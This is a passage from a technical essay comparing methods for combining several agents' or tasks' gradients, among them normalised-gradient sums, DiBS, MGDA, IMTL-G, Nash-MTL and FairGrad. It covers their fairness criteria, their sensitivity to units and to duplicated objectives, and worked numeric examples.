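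A defender of the rule can reply that the third agent's curvature may be 100 times the others' only because its costs are in cents and theirs are in dollars. In dollars, the third agent's cost would be $(x-10)^2/2$, and the rule's choice of 0 would give a total cost of 50. The lowest possible total would be 33.3, at $x = 3.33$, so the rule's choice would cost 1.5 times the minimum instead of 51 times.

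The agents' preferred directions don't distinguish the two cases, because they are the same in both. Neither do the agents' choices between lotteries, which determine each agent's utility only up to a positive factor. A comparison with something else that matters about equally to all three, such as time, would help. Suppose the third agent would queue for 100 minutes to move $x$ from 5 to 6, while each of the others would queue for only one minute to move it from 5 to 4. If a minute of queuing is about equally unpleasant for everyone, the factor of 100 is real. If all three would instead queue for about the same time, the factor comes from the units. Offers of money are weaker evidence when incomes differ. Direct evidence of the consequences also counts, for instance that the third agent would lose a home and the others a view.

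In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in random dictatorship, a mechanism that picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. It also ignores intensity, because what someone would choose depends only on the direction of their preferences. They prove that the total welfare it produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible. In the worst case, which resembles the three-agent example, a small group cares a great deal about something that a large majority weakly opposes.

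They did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, while in the trolley and language model data they also disagreed about direction. Differences in estimated strength are only weak evidence about what is at stake for people. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate preferences with a model in which people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. Someone who answers carefully therefore appears to have stronger preferences than someone who answers carelessly, even if both have the same amount to gain or lose.

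### Agents who already have nearly what they want

The reply about units doesn't cover differences in intensity within a single agent. In the example, moving $x$ from 10 to 9.9 saves the first agent 0.995, while moving it from 0.1 to 0 saves 0.005. The first move is worth 199 times as much to the same agent in any units, but the rule gives the agent the same influence at both points.

At $x = 0.1$, the first two agents are almost satisfied, but the rule still moves $x$ towards 0. Moving from 0.1 to 0 reduces their combined loss by 0.01 and increases the third agent's loss by 99.5. Even if we remove the factor of 100 as a matter of units, the third agent's loss increases by 0.995, about 100 times the others' combined gain.

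### Weighting each direction by distance

Gupta and colleagues propose a remedy that still doesn't need to know anyone's costs. A mediator knows each agent's ideal point $x_i^*$ and can ask for the agent's preferred direction at any other point. They call the source of these answers a direction oracle. Their method, the direction-based bargaining solution (DiBS), weights each normalised gradient by the distance to that agent's ideal point:

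$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k \sum_i \lVert x_k - x_i^* \rVert\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}.$$

The step sizes $\alpha_k$ are positive. Without the distances, this would be the sum of normalised gradients. An increasing transformation of an agent's cost changes neither the direction of its gradient nor the agent's ideal point, so DiBS is as insensitive to such transformations as that sum is.

On a line, each term in the sum equals $x - x_i^*$, so the method settles at the average of the ideal points. With two agents whose ideal points are 0 and 1, it reaches 0.5, and the outcome no longer depends on the starting point.

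With the three agents, it settles at 3.33, where the total cost is 2,233, less than half the cost of choosing 0 but still 23 times the minimum. An agent's distance from its ideal point doesn't measure how much the agent minds being that far away. The weights also remove the limit on each agent's influence that discourages lying, since an agent can gain influence by claiming a more distant ideal point.

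Gupta and colleagues show that DiBS has some properties that economists often require of a bargaining solution. Its resting points are Pareto stationary, and the order of the agents makes no difference. If there is only one resting point, the solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options other than the chosen one doesn't change the choice.

This last property depends on their assumption that all Pareto optimal points lie in the interior of the option set. Suppose the options run from $-5$ to 15 and two agents have ideal points at 0 and 10, so the solution is 5. Removing all options below 4 makes 4 the first agent's best remaining option and moves the solution to 7. The assumption excludes this case, so the property covers only removals that leave every agent's ideal point available.

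They also state a convergence theorem for strongly convex costs, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The gradients must not change too fast, and the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. But the proof has a gap. It needs $v^\top (Dh_i)\, v$ to be positive for every direction $v$, where $h_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s term in the sum and $Dh_i$ is its matrix of derivatives, but it checks only directions parallel or perpendicular to the agent's gradient. For the cost $(x^2 + 100y^2)/2$ at the point $(1, 0.01)$, the direction $v = (1, 0.5)$ makes this expression about $-7.6$. The theorem may still be true, but the argument works only for costs that curve by similar amounts in every direction.

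### What directions can't reveal

Gupta and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only directions, including their own, can always find either of two standard solutions from bargaining theory, even if all the costs are convex. Both solutions compare an agent's cost $f_i(x)$ with $d_i$, the cost the agent would bear if the parties failed to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains $d_i - f_i(x)$. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

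The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some deterministic method always finds the Nash solution. Take a problem and apply an increasing transformation to one agent's cost that moves the Nash solution. The method receives the same directions, so it returns the same point, which is wrong for at least one of the two problems. The same argument works for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Their example has costs of $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $d_i = 1$ for both agents. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both at $x = 0.5$. Replacing $x^2$ with $x^4$ doesn't change the first agent's ideal point or its cost at either end of the interval, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution must now satisfy $1 - x^4 = 1 - (x-1)^2$, so $x^2 = 1 - x$ and $x \approx 0.62$.

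This result comes from missing information about how quickly a single agent's losses grow as $x$ moves away from that agent's ideal point. It doesn't come from difficulty comparing agents, because both solutions ignore the units of each agent's cost.

### Experiments with transformed costs

In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues arranged ten simulated agents from two groups in a plane. All the agents were attracted to the centre, and each preferred to be close to its own group and further from the other. DiBS, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution all gave reasonable arrangements. The researchers then squared one group's costs, keeping their signs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky arrangements shifted to favour that group, while the DiBS arrangement stayed the same. DiBS is designed to be unaffected by such transformations, so the experiment illustrates this property more than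 it tests it.

A second experiment tested whether a mediator can estimate directions by asking only which of two options each agent prefers. Ten simulated investors shared a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, and the mediator made between 1 and 10,000 comparisons per investor at each step. Gupta and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the estimated and exact solutions, divided by the distance from the starting portfolio to the exact solution. More comparisons reduced the error, and larger portfolios needed more of them. The median error stayed below 1 even with few comparisons, which means only that the result was closer to the exact solution than the starting portfolio was.

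When the agents are tasks for a neural network, nobody knows the ideal points. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines each task's ideal point as the best point within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the current parameters, according to the linear approximation. Every task's ideal point is then exactly $\epsilon$ away, so the distance weights are equal and the one-step version is the sum of normalised gradients.

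The correction for distance is therefore lost. Murthy and colleagues criticise the IMTL-G method because it can stop at $(0, 0.9)$ when two tasks have ideal points at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Their own network method stops there too, even with several steps per update. The two normalised gradients are opposite and the local ideal points are equally far away, so every step is zero. Only the original DiBS, which uses the true ideal points, moves to $(0, 0)$.

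The network version is still insensitive to transformations, which can be useful. Murthy and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and changed the reward $r$ for one task at a time, for example to $e^r$. The table gives the average success rate over ten runs.

| Method | Original rewards | "Reach" changed | "Window open" changed | "Peg insert" changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of normalised gradients | 89% | 85% | 92% | 70% |
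| Plain sum of losses | 85% | 48% | 20% | 23% |
| Nash-MTL | 97% | unstable | unstable | unstable |

The sum of normalised gradients did much better than the other two methods after the researchers transformed the rewards, but not with the original rewards. Its success rate could still change because they transformed the reward at each moment rather than the final loss. The transformed rewards can add up to a different ranking of the robot's behaviours, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply exactly. The new scales in this experiment were arbitrary, so it was right to ignore them.

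### Splitting one agent into copies

Suppose one agent on a line wants 0 and another wants 10. If the first agent's objective enters the sum twice, that agent has twice the influence, and the rule moves the point to 0 instead of leaving it where it starts.

Splitting an objective $f$ into two equal halves doesn't change the plain sum, because $f/2 + f/2 = f$. Normalising gives each half a gradient of length one, so $f$ counts twice. In the earlier example with three gradients, adding a second copy of $(1, 0)$ turned a step that improved every objective into one that worsened the objective with gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$.

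Near-copies have almost the same effect. Suppose an engineer replaces a loss for detecting vehicles with separate losses for cars and lorries, and their gradients are 10 degrees apart. Their normalised gradients add up to a vector of length $2\cos 5^\circ \approx 1.99$, compared with 2 for identical copies. Searching for exact duplicates therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Whether the extra influence is unfair depends on what the copies represent. It would be unfair to count two people as one because they want the same thing, but two losses for one task, or two accounts that belong to one client, should count as one. Gradients don't show which case applies, so someone has to decide what counts as one agent and give each of its $m$ copies a weight of $1/m$. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (Zhao, 2026) analyses a version of Nash bargaining in which each task has a budget, and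 dividing one budget among the copies leaves the update direction unchanged.

### Changing the units of a parameter

Normalising removes the units of the objectives but not those of the parameters. Suppose we measure the second parameter in units ten times as large, so that $y = 10y'$. A change of one unit in $y'$ then has ten times the effect on every cost. The gradient $(1, 0)$ stays the same, but $(-0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(-0.6, 8)$, which has length 8.02. The new sum of normalised gradients is

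$$(1,\ 0) + (-0.075,\ 0.997) = (0.925,\ 0.997).$$

One unit of $y'$ is ten units of $y$, so in the original coordinates the step lies along $(0.925, 9.97)$. Its slope is 10.8, compared with 2 for the original sum, $(0.4, 0.8)$.

The plain sum also takes a different step, with a slope that goes from 2 to 200. But its resting points stay the same, because gradients that add up to zero in one set of units also do so in the other. The normalised rule's resting points generally change, because the agents' relative weights change: the rule used to divide both gradients by 1, and now it divides the first by 1 and the second by 8.02. In the earlier example with a triangle of ideal points, a change like this moved the outcome from the centre to one agent's ideal point.

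Neural network parameters have no natural units. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes other inputs on unchanged, so in a network of these units we can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling does change the gradient lengths, usually by different factors for different tasks.

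### Equality of power

One argument for equal influence comes from tasks whose gradients are orthogonal. Suppose we choose a step $d$ of length at most one by the Nash criterion, which maximises the product of the improvements $g_i \cdot d$. We can write $d = \sum_i c_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the normalised gradient and $\ell_i$ the original length. The improvements are then $\ell_i c_i$, and their product is

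$$\Big(\prod_i \ell_i\Big)\Big(\prod_i c_i\Big).$$

The gradients' lengths only multiply the product by a constant, so the product is largest when all the $c_i$ are equal, which gives the direction of the sum of normalised gradients. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) calls this "the obvious scale invariant solution". Maximising the product and summing normalised gradients can give different directions when there are three or more gradients and they aren't orthogonal.

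In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl offer a more general defence. They start from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that people have equal shares of resources when those shares are equally valuable to others. A public decision gives everyone the same outcome, leaving no shares to equalise, so they propose that each agent should be able to impose the same total loss on everyone else by changing the outcome.

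They give agent $i$ the cost

$$c_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_j - y_{ij})^2,$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the agent's ideal level for issue $j$, $w_{ij}$ is how much the agent cares about that issue, and $c_i$ is an unknown scale. Each agent may shift the outcome by $\delta_i$, as long as society's total cost rises by no more than a fixed amount $\gamma$. At the outcome with the lowest total cost, this limit becomes

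$$\sum_j q_j\, \delta_{ij}^2 \le \gamma, \qquad q_j = \sum_k c_k w_{kj} .$$

The more society cares about an issue, the harder it is for one agent to move it. The scales $c_i$ are set so that every agent would gain equally from a slightly larger limit. If $g_i$ is the gradient before applying the scale, this amounts to dividing it by

$$\sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2 / q_j}\,,$$

and the chosen outcome is where the rescaled gradients add up to zero. This is the sum of normalised gradients with a different definition of length, and the two agree when society cares equally about every issue.

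The new length solves the problem with the parameters' units. In the example, let $q_1 = q_2 = 1$ at first. Changing to $y'$ multiplies $q_2$ by 100, so the length of $(-0.6, 8)$ is $\sqrt{0.36 + 64/100} = 1$, the same as before.

With a single issue, equality of power selects the median of the ideal points however strongly people feel, so a large population divided like the three agents would still end up at 0. Immorlica and colleagues argue that without payments there is no true scale of utility to maximise. This is a good reply if we know only which way people want the policy to move, but it is weaker when we have other evidence, such as how long each person would queue.

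They also cite the political theorist Robert Dahl's principle that "the good or interests of each person must be given equal consideration". But equal consideration of interests needn't mean equal influence. If one person would lose a home and two others would lose a view, someone can consider all three equally and still favour the first.

Their main theorem shows that a suitable outcome and set of scales exist, up to an error that disappears as the population grows. It assumes quadratic costs in which the issues don't interact. They leave open whether people would have a reason to answer honestly and how to compute the outcome, though they expect a step-by-step procedure could find it.

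### A fair share of many decisions

Equal influence for each person doesn't guarantee that a minority ever gets its way. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a rule that a group adopts once and then uses many times, such as a formula for ranking patients who need a kidney. Each type of voter has a preferred vector of weights on the patients' features, scaled to length one. In the paper, a rule is proportional if each type that makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the population agrees with at least that share of the rule's pairwise rankings.

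The usual approach averages the voters' vectors, which gives the same direction as summing normalised gradients weighted by population share. Suppose 60% of voters prefer one vector and 40% prefer its exact opposite. The average is 0.2 times the majority's vector. A ranking depends only on the direction of the weights, so the majority agrees with every ranking and the minority with none.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises the population-weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. If the items' features are equally likely to point in any direction, two vectors at an angle $\theta$ agree on a fraction $1 - \theta/180^\circ$ of pairs. In the example, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's vector and 108 degrees from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 60% of its rankings and the minority with 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that,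 under this assumption about the features, the angular mean is proportional for any set of voter types.

This compromise suits repeated rankings better than a training step. The vector at 72 degrees puts a weight of 0.31 on what the majority wants and 0.95 on a feature that neither group cares about. In repeated rankings, that feature acts rather like a lottery that decides which group gets its way. If used to update shared parameters, the same vector would mostly move them in a direction that helps neither group, and it would still worsen the minority's objective.

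The researchers compared the methods on three datasets of people's preferences about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations. Voters mostly agreed, and the average and the angular mean were never more than 1.2 degrees apart. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which voters' vectors differed most. In the kidney data, the worst-off voter then got 0.3 times a proportional share under the average and 3.3 times under the angular mean.

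These shares are very small because each of the 404 voters counted as a separate type, and each type was entitled to agree with about 0.25% of the rankings. The worst-off voter agreed with roughly 0.07% of the rankings under the average and 0.8% under the angular mean, so was almost always overruled under both. The guarantee is much more useful to a minority of 40% than to a single person with unusual views.

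## Choosing the weights by an explicit fairness criterion

Summing normalised gradients gives every objective the same influence, regardless of how its gradient relates to the others. An alternative is to specify what a fair step should achieve, then compute the weights that produce it. Let $r_i = g_i \cdot d$ be the rate at which objective $i$ improves when the parameters move against $d$. A fairness criterion scores the rates $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and the method chooses the direction with the best score. Doubling $d$ doubles every rate, so each method also needs a limit or penalty on the length of $d$.

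### Maximising the smallest improvement

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) scores a direction by the objective that improves least. It solves

$$\max_d\ \Big( \min_i\ g_i \cdot d \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2 \Big).$$

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, published the method under this name and proved that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. Mukai in 1980 and Fliege and Svaiter in 2000 had already proposed it independently, and Sener and Koltun later applied it to multi-task networks.

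Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, derive the solution by duality. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so the problem is the same as

$$\max_d\ \min_{\lambda}\ \Big( \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \cdot d \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2 \Big),$$

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. This expression is concave in $d$ and linear in $\lambda$, so we can swap the maximum and the minimum without changing the value. For fixed weights, the best $d$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, and the expression then equals half its squared length. Minimising over the weights gives

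$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i^*\, g_i, \qquad \lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \Big\lVert \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The max-min direction is therefore the minimum-norm direction. Every objective with a positive weight improves at the rate $\lVert d \rVert^2$, and the others improve at least as fast.

For two gradients, the weight on $g_1$ is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{g_2 \cdot (g_2 - g_1)}{\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2},$$

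replaced by 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. In the running example, with $g_1 = (10, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, this is $7/113 \approx 0.062$, and the direction is about $(0.057, 0.750)$. Both objectives improve at the rate 0.57. Because $g_1$ is ten times as long as $g_2$, equal rates are possible only if $d$ is almost perpendicular to $g_1$. The angle is 86 degrees with $g_1$ and 41 degrees with $g_2$, so the rule leans towards the objective with the small gradient. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Impartial Multi-Task Learning*, describe this as a general bias: when all the weights are positive, the projection of $d$ onto each gradient is inversely proportional to that gradient's length.

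The bias makes the direction depend on the objectives' units. In this example, the directions that improve both objectives lie between 36.9 and 90 degrees from $g_1$. MGDA's direction is at 85.7 degrees, but it moves to 63.4 degrees if we multiply objective 1 by 0.1, and to 54.0 degrees if we multiply it by 0.05. We can get any direction strictly inside the range by choosing the factor, but none outside it. A bad choice of units can therefore make MGDA give one objective almost all the benefit, but it can't make MGDA worsen an objective, as can happen with the plain sum.

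The criterion is reasonable if a unit of improvement is worth the same to every agent. Even then, it favours the agent that is improving most slowly, which may not be the worst off. An agent close to its ideal point usually has a short gradient, so MGDA can give most of the weight to the agent that is already best off.

### Where the shortest vector gets stuck

The minimum-norm direction vanishes as soon as any one gradient does. Hu and Yu illustrate the consequences with three objectives,

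$$f_1 = w_0^2 + w_1^2, \qquad f_2 = w_0^2 + w_2^2, \qquad f_3 = w_0^2 + w_3^2 .$$

The only Pareto optimal point is the origin. At $(0, 0, 3, 4)$, the first gradient is zero, so MGDA stops, although reducing $w_2$ and $w_3$ would improve the other two objectives without affecting the first. The sum of normalised gradients continues because a zero gradient contributes nothing under its convention. It reaches the origin if the steps shrink.

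Hu and Yu propose running MGDA separately on groups of parameters, so that an objective has no influence on parameters it doesn't depend on. In the example this finds the origin. But splitting the parameters too finely can create new places to get stuck. Take

$$f_1 = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2, \qquad f_2 = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_2^2$$

at the point $(1, 1)$. Changing $w_1$ alone can't improve $f_2$, and changing $w_2$ alone can't improve $f_1$, so neither parameter moves, although the origin is better for both objectives. Their algorithm avoids this by drawing a graph that links each objective to the parameters it depends on, and merging parameters that lie on a common cycle. They prove that the resulting stopping condition rules out some false solutions without losing any Pareto optimal point.

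Two opposed gradients cause a similar problem, because their average is close to zero. Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier across ten clients while an attacker submitted a noisy reversal of one client's gradient at every step. MGDA put weights of nearly one half on opposing gradients, so its updates became very short, and accuracy reached only 21%, compared with 54% without the attacker.

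They then capped each weight. This is also a fairness criterion, since it maximises the average rate of the worst-off fraction of objectives instead of the rate of the single worst. With a cap of 0.1, accuracy rose to about 52%. However, a weighted average of eleven gradients with weights of at most 0.1 can't differ much from a plain average, so this result is weak evidence about the intermediate criterion. If the attacker's gradient were exactly opposite to one client's, the two would cancel in the sum of normalised gradients, leaving the contributions of the other nine clients.

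### Normalising before taking the shortest vector

Applying MGDA to the unit vectors $u_i = g_i/\lVert g_i \rVert$ removes the dependence on the objectives' units. Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues (2020), in *Follow the bisector*, call this the equiangular direction method:

$$d = \sum_i \beta_i^*\, u_i, \qquad \beta^* = \arg\min_\beta \Big\lVert \sum_i \beta_i\, u_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

By the same argument as before, $u_i \cdot d = \lVert d \rVert^2$ for every objective with a positive weight, and $u_i \cdot d \ge \lVert d \rVert^2$ for the others. Dividing by $\lVert d \rVert$ turns these products into cosines, so $d$ makes the same angle with every gradient that has a positive weight, and an equal or smaller angle with the rest. This choice of $d$ minimises the largest angle between the direction and any gradient.

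Katrutsa and colleagues describe the result as an equal relative decrease in the objectives, where "relative" means relative to the lengths of the gradients, not to the values of the losses. For example, if losses of 100 and 2 have gradients of equal length, a step that lowers the first by 1 also lowers the second by 1. This is a 1% decrease in the first loss and a 50% decrease in the second.

For two gradients, the shortest vector is half the sum of the normalised gradients, as in Yin's method with $\varepsilon = 0$. In the example, this vector is $(0.2, 0.4)$, at 63.4 degrees to each gradient.

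Katrutsa and colleagues set the step length by dividing $d$ by $\sum_i \beta_i^*/\lVert g_i \rVert$, which makes the direction a weighted average of the original gradients. They prove that if the method runs forever, some subsequence of its points converges to a Pareto stationary point. The theorem of Hu and colleagues also applies to this scaled direction, because the direction is a weighted average that conflicts with no gradient. It gives a stronger result, that $\gamma$ falls at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$.

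The scaling can make steps short. In a fraud-detection test at the lowest learning rate, the equiangular method took 150 epochs (rounds of training) to converge and MGDA took 300, while ordinary training on a weighted sum took 30.

### Requiring equal angles for every objective

Liu and colleagues use a stricter condition in a method called IMTL-G. They require the same projection onto every gradient, including those that the equiangular method would give no weight:

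$$u_1 \cdot d = u_2 \cdot d = \dots = u_m \cdot d .$$

If the gradients are linearly independent and $d$ must be a linear combination of them, these $m - 1$ equations determine $d$ up to a factor. Liu and colleagues fix the factor by requiring the coefficients to sum to one, which gives a closed-form solution. The coefficients can be negative.

Insisting on equality can hold everyone back. Take three unit gradients, a mirror image of an example by Hu and colleagues:

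$$u_1 = (0.866,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = (-0.866,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad u_3 = (0,\ 0.995,\ 0.1).$$

The third gradient lies almost exactly between the other two. The equiangular method chooses the direction $(0, 1, 0)$, which improves the first two objectives at the rate 0.5 per unit of step length and the third at 0.995. Requiring equal projections rules out the third objective's faster improvement and gives the direction of $(0, 1, -4.95)$ instead. All three objectives then improve at the rate 0.099, about a fifth of the slowest rate under the equiangular method. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* makes the same criticism in general terms, noting that IMTL-G can accept a worse result for the sake of equality.

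Requiring the coefficients to sum to one causes a more serious problem. Suppose the original gradients have lengths 10, 10 and 1. Producing $(0, 1, -4.95)$ requires coefficients of about 5 for each of the first two gradients and about $-49.5$ for the third. Their sum is about $-39.5$, and dividing by this negative total reverses the direction. The published method then worsens all three objectives, although a step that improves them all exists.

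Liu and colleagues state that rescaling the losses doesn't change IMTL-G's direction, but the example shows that this is true only up to sign. If we multiply the third loss by ten, its coefficient becomes $-4.95$, the total becomes about 5.1, and IMTL-G improves every objective. Scaling $d$ so that the common projection is positive would fix the sign, but progress would still be slow.

They also prove that if every pair of gradients meets at the same angle, IMTL-G has the same direction as the sum of normalised gradients. Let $c$ be the cosine of that angle and $s$ the sum of the $m$ unit gradients. Then

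$$u_i \cdot s = 1 + (m - 1)c$$

for every $i$, so $s$ already has equal projections. The condition always holds for two gradients. The average $s/m$ also satisfies the condition for the shortest vector, so the equiangular method agrees too.

### Bargaining over each step

Nash-MTL maximises the product of the rates. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* derives it by treating the objectives as players who bargain over the update, and the parameters stay unchanged if the players don't agree. John Nash's theory of bargaining imposes four conditions on the agreement: nobody can gain without someone else losing, and the chosen option stays the same if the players are reordered, if options they didn't choose are removed, or if a player's utility is rescaled. Only the option with the largest product of gains satisfies all four.

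The paper describes the rescaling condition as the least natural of the four for training on several tasks, but defends it on the grounds that one long gradient could otherwise dominate. Scale invariance is therefore an assumption of the method. The theory gives no reason to ignore scale if the agents really have different amounts at stake.

Maximising the product is the same as maximising $\sum_i \log(g_i \cdot d)$. With a limit on the length of $d$, the best direction uses the full length, and the derivative of the criterion there must point along $d$:

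$$\sum_i \frac{g_i}{g_i \cdot d} \;\propto\; d .$$

Hence $d = \sum_i a_i g_i$, where, after choosing a convenient length for $d$, each weight is $a_i = 1/(g_i \cdot d)$. An objective that would otherwise improve slowly gets a large weight. If $G$ is the matrix with the gradients as its columns, substituting for $d$ gives

$$(G^\top G)\,a = 1/a ,$$

where $1/a$ means taking the reciprocal of each entry.

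For two objectives, write $\ell_i$ for the length of $g_i$ and $\theta$ for the angle between the gradients. Multiplying each equation by its own $a_i$ gives

$$(a_1\ell_1)^2 + a_1\ell_1\, a_2\ell_2 \cos\theta = 1, \qquad (a_2\ell_2)^2 + a_1\ell_1\, a_2\ell_2 \cos\theta = 1 .$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $(a_1\ell_1)^2 = (a_2\ell_2)^2$. Both weights are positive, so $a_1\ell_1 = a_2\ell_2$. Calling this common value $k$, we get

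$$d = a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 = k\,(u_1 + u_2),$$

which has the direction of the sum of normalised gradients. In the running example, $k = 1/\sqrt{0.4} \approx 1.58$, the weights are 0.158 and 1.58, and $d = (0.63, 1.26)$.

For more objectives, we can try $a_i = k/\ell_i$ in the same way. Equation $i$ becomes $k^2\, u_i \cdot s = 1$, which a single $k$ can satisfy only if $u_i \cdot s$ is the same for every $i$. This is true whenever all pairs of gradients meet at the same angle, which includes the orthogonal case covered earlier. Nash-MTL, IMTL-G with the correct sign, the equiangular method and the sum of normalised gradients then all have the same direction. Their directions differ only when some gradients are more closely aligned with $s$ than others.

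The bargaining in Nash-MTL covers only one step, so it doesn't lead to the Nash solution of the whole problem. For the two agents on a line with costs $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, Nash-MTL stays at $x = 0.99$ if it starts there, although the Nash solution is $x = 0.5$.

The equation also fixes the length of $d$. Since $a_i\,(g_i \cdot d) = 1$ for each of the $m$ objectives, summing over the objectives gives $\lVert d \rVert^2 = m$. The raw update therefore keeps the same length even close to a Pareto stationary point, where the weights grow without limit, so the step size has to shrink. The paper's convergence proof uses the step size $\min_i 1/(L m a_i)$, where $L$ bounds how fast each gradient changes.

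With three or more objectives, the equation usually needs a numerical solver. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* approximates the solution by solving a sequence of convex problems. When training a simulated robot on ten tasks, Nash-MTL took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 seconds for ordinary joint training, partly because it needs a separate gradient for each task. Recomputing the weights only once every 50 steps reduced the time to 8.6 seconds, but the success rate fell from 91% to 85%.

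### A family from the plain sum to max-min

Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, place several of these criteria in one family. Engineers use the same family to share the capacity of a communication network among its users. The method, called FairGrad, maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{(g_i \cdot d)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \qquad \text{subject to } g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

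with a limit on the length of $d$. For $\alpha = 1$, a logarithm replaces each term. The same steps as for Nash-MTL lead to

$$d = \sum_i w_i\, g_i, \qquad w_i = (g_i \cdot d)^{-\alpha}, \qquad (G^\top G)\,w = w^{-1/\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight a slow objective gets. If one objective improves half as fast as another, its weight is the same for $\alpha = 0$, twice as large for $\alpha = 1$ and four times as large for $\alpha = 2$. These values correspond to the plain sum, Nash-MTL and a criterion that network engineers call minimum potential delay. Minimum potential delay minimises $\sum_i 1/r_i$, the sum of the times the objectives would take to improve by one unit each. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the slowest objective matters, and the direction approaches MGDA's.

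The table applies the family to the running example. It gives the angle from $g_1$ and both rates of improvement in original units, for a direction of length one.

| Criterion | Angle | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.9° | 9.96 | −0.53 |
| $\alpha$ just above 0 | 36.9° | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 44.9° | 7.08 | 0.14 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (Nash-MTL) | 63.4° | 4.47 | 0.45 |
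| $\alpha = 2$ | 76.8° | 2.28 | 0.64 |
| $\alpha \to \infty$ (MGDA) | 85.7° | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The direction can jump between the top two rows, as $\alpha$ reaches zero. Ban and Ji equate $\alpha = 0$ with the plain sum, since all the weights are then 1. But for any positive $\alpha$, the weight on an objective grows without limit as its rate approaches zero, so every rate stays positive. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the direction therefore approaches the plain sum's direction only if the plain sum doesn't conflict with any gradient. Otherwise, it approaches the edge of the range of directions that harm no objective.

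Multiplying objective $i$ by $c$ multiplies its term in the criterion by $c^{1-\alpha}$. With $c = 100$, this is like giving the objective 10 times the weight for $\alpha = 0.5$, and one hundredth of the weight for $\alpha = 2$. Measuring an objective in smaller units, which makes its numbers larger, therefore increases its influence when $\alpha$ is below 1 and reduces it when $\alpha$ is above 1. Nash-MTL, the case $\alpha = 1$, is the only member of the family that doesn't need comparable units, because rescaling an objective only adds the constant $\log c$ to the criterion, which doesn't affect the best direction.

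This limits how far $\alpha$ can be interpreted as a degree of fairness. Someone who picks $\alpha = 2$ to protect slow objectives needs to know that they are slow, and that their losses aren't just measured in larger units, such as metres instead of millimetres. In the running example, multiplying objective 1 by one tenth makes the two gradients equal in length, and every positive $\alpha$ then gives 63.4 degrees.

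Hu and colleagues obtain the same ordering from the power mean of the rates,

$$\Big( \frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p},$$

with $p = 1 - \alpha$. This is the ordinary average for $p = 1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. Their analysis also strengthens the convergence results. The original proofs for Nash-MTL and FairGrad assume that the gradients are linearly independent except at Pareto stationary points, which excludes two identical tasks. Hu and colleagues show that $\gamma$ falls at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ without this assumption, provided the method rescales each direction to be a weighted average of the gradients.

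### How the rules count copies

The criteria also differ most clearly when some tasks are identical. In the earlier example with gradients $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, all of length one, the sum of normalised gradients harms the third objective. The table gives each direction's angle from $(1, 0)$ and the rates, again for a direction of length one.

| Rule | Angle | Objectives 1 and 2 | Objective 3 |
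|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of normalised gradients | 29.7° | 0.87 | −0.12 |
| Nash-MTL | 55.7° | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| FairGrad, $\alpha = 2$ | 59.1° | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| MGDA and the equiangular method | 63.4° | 0.45 | 0.45 |

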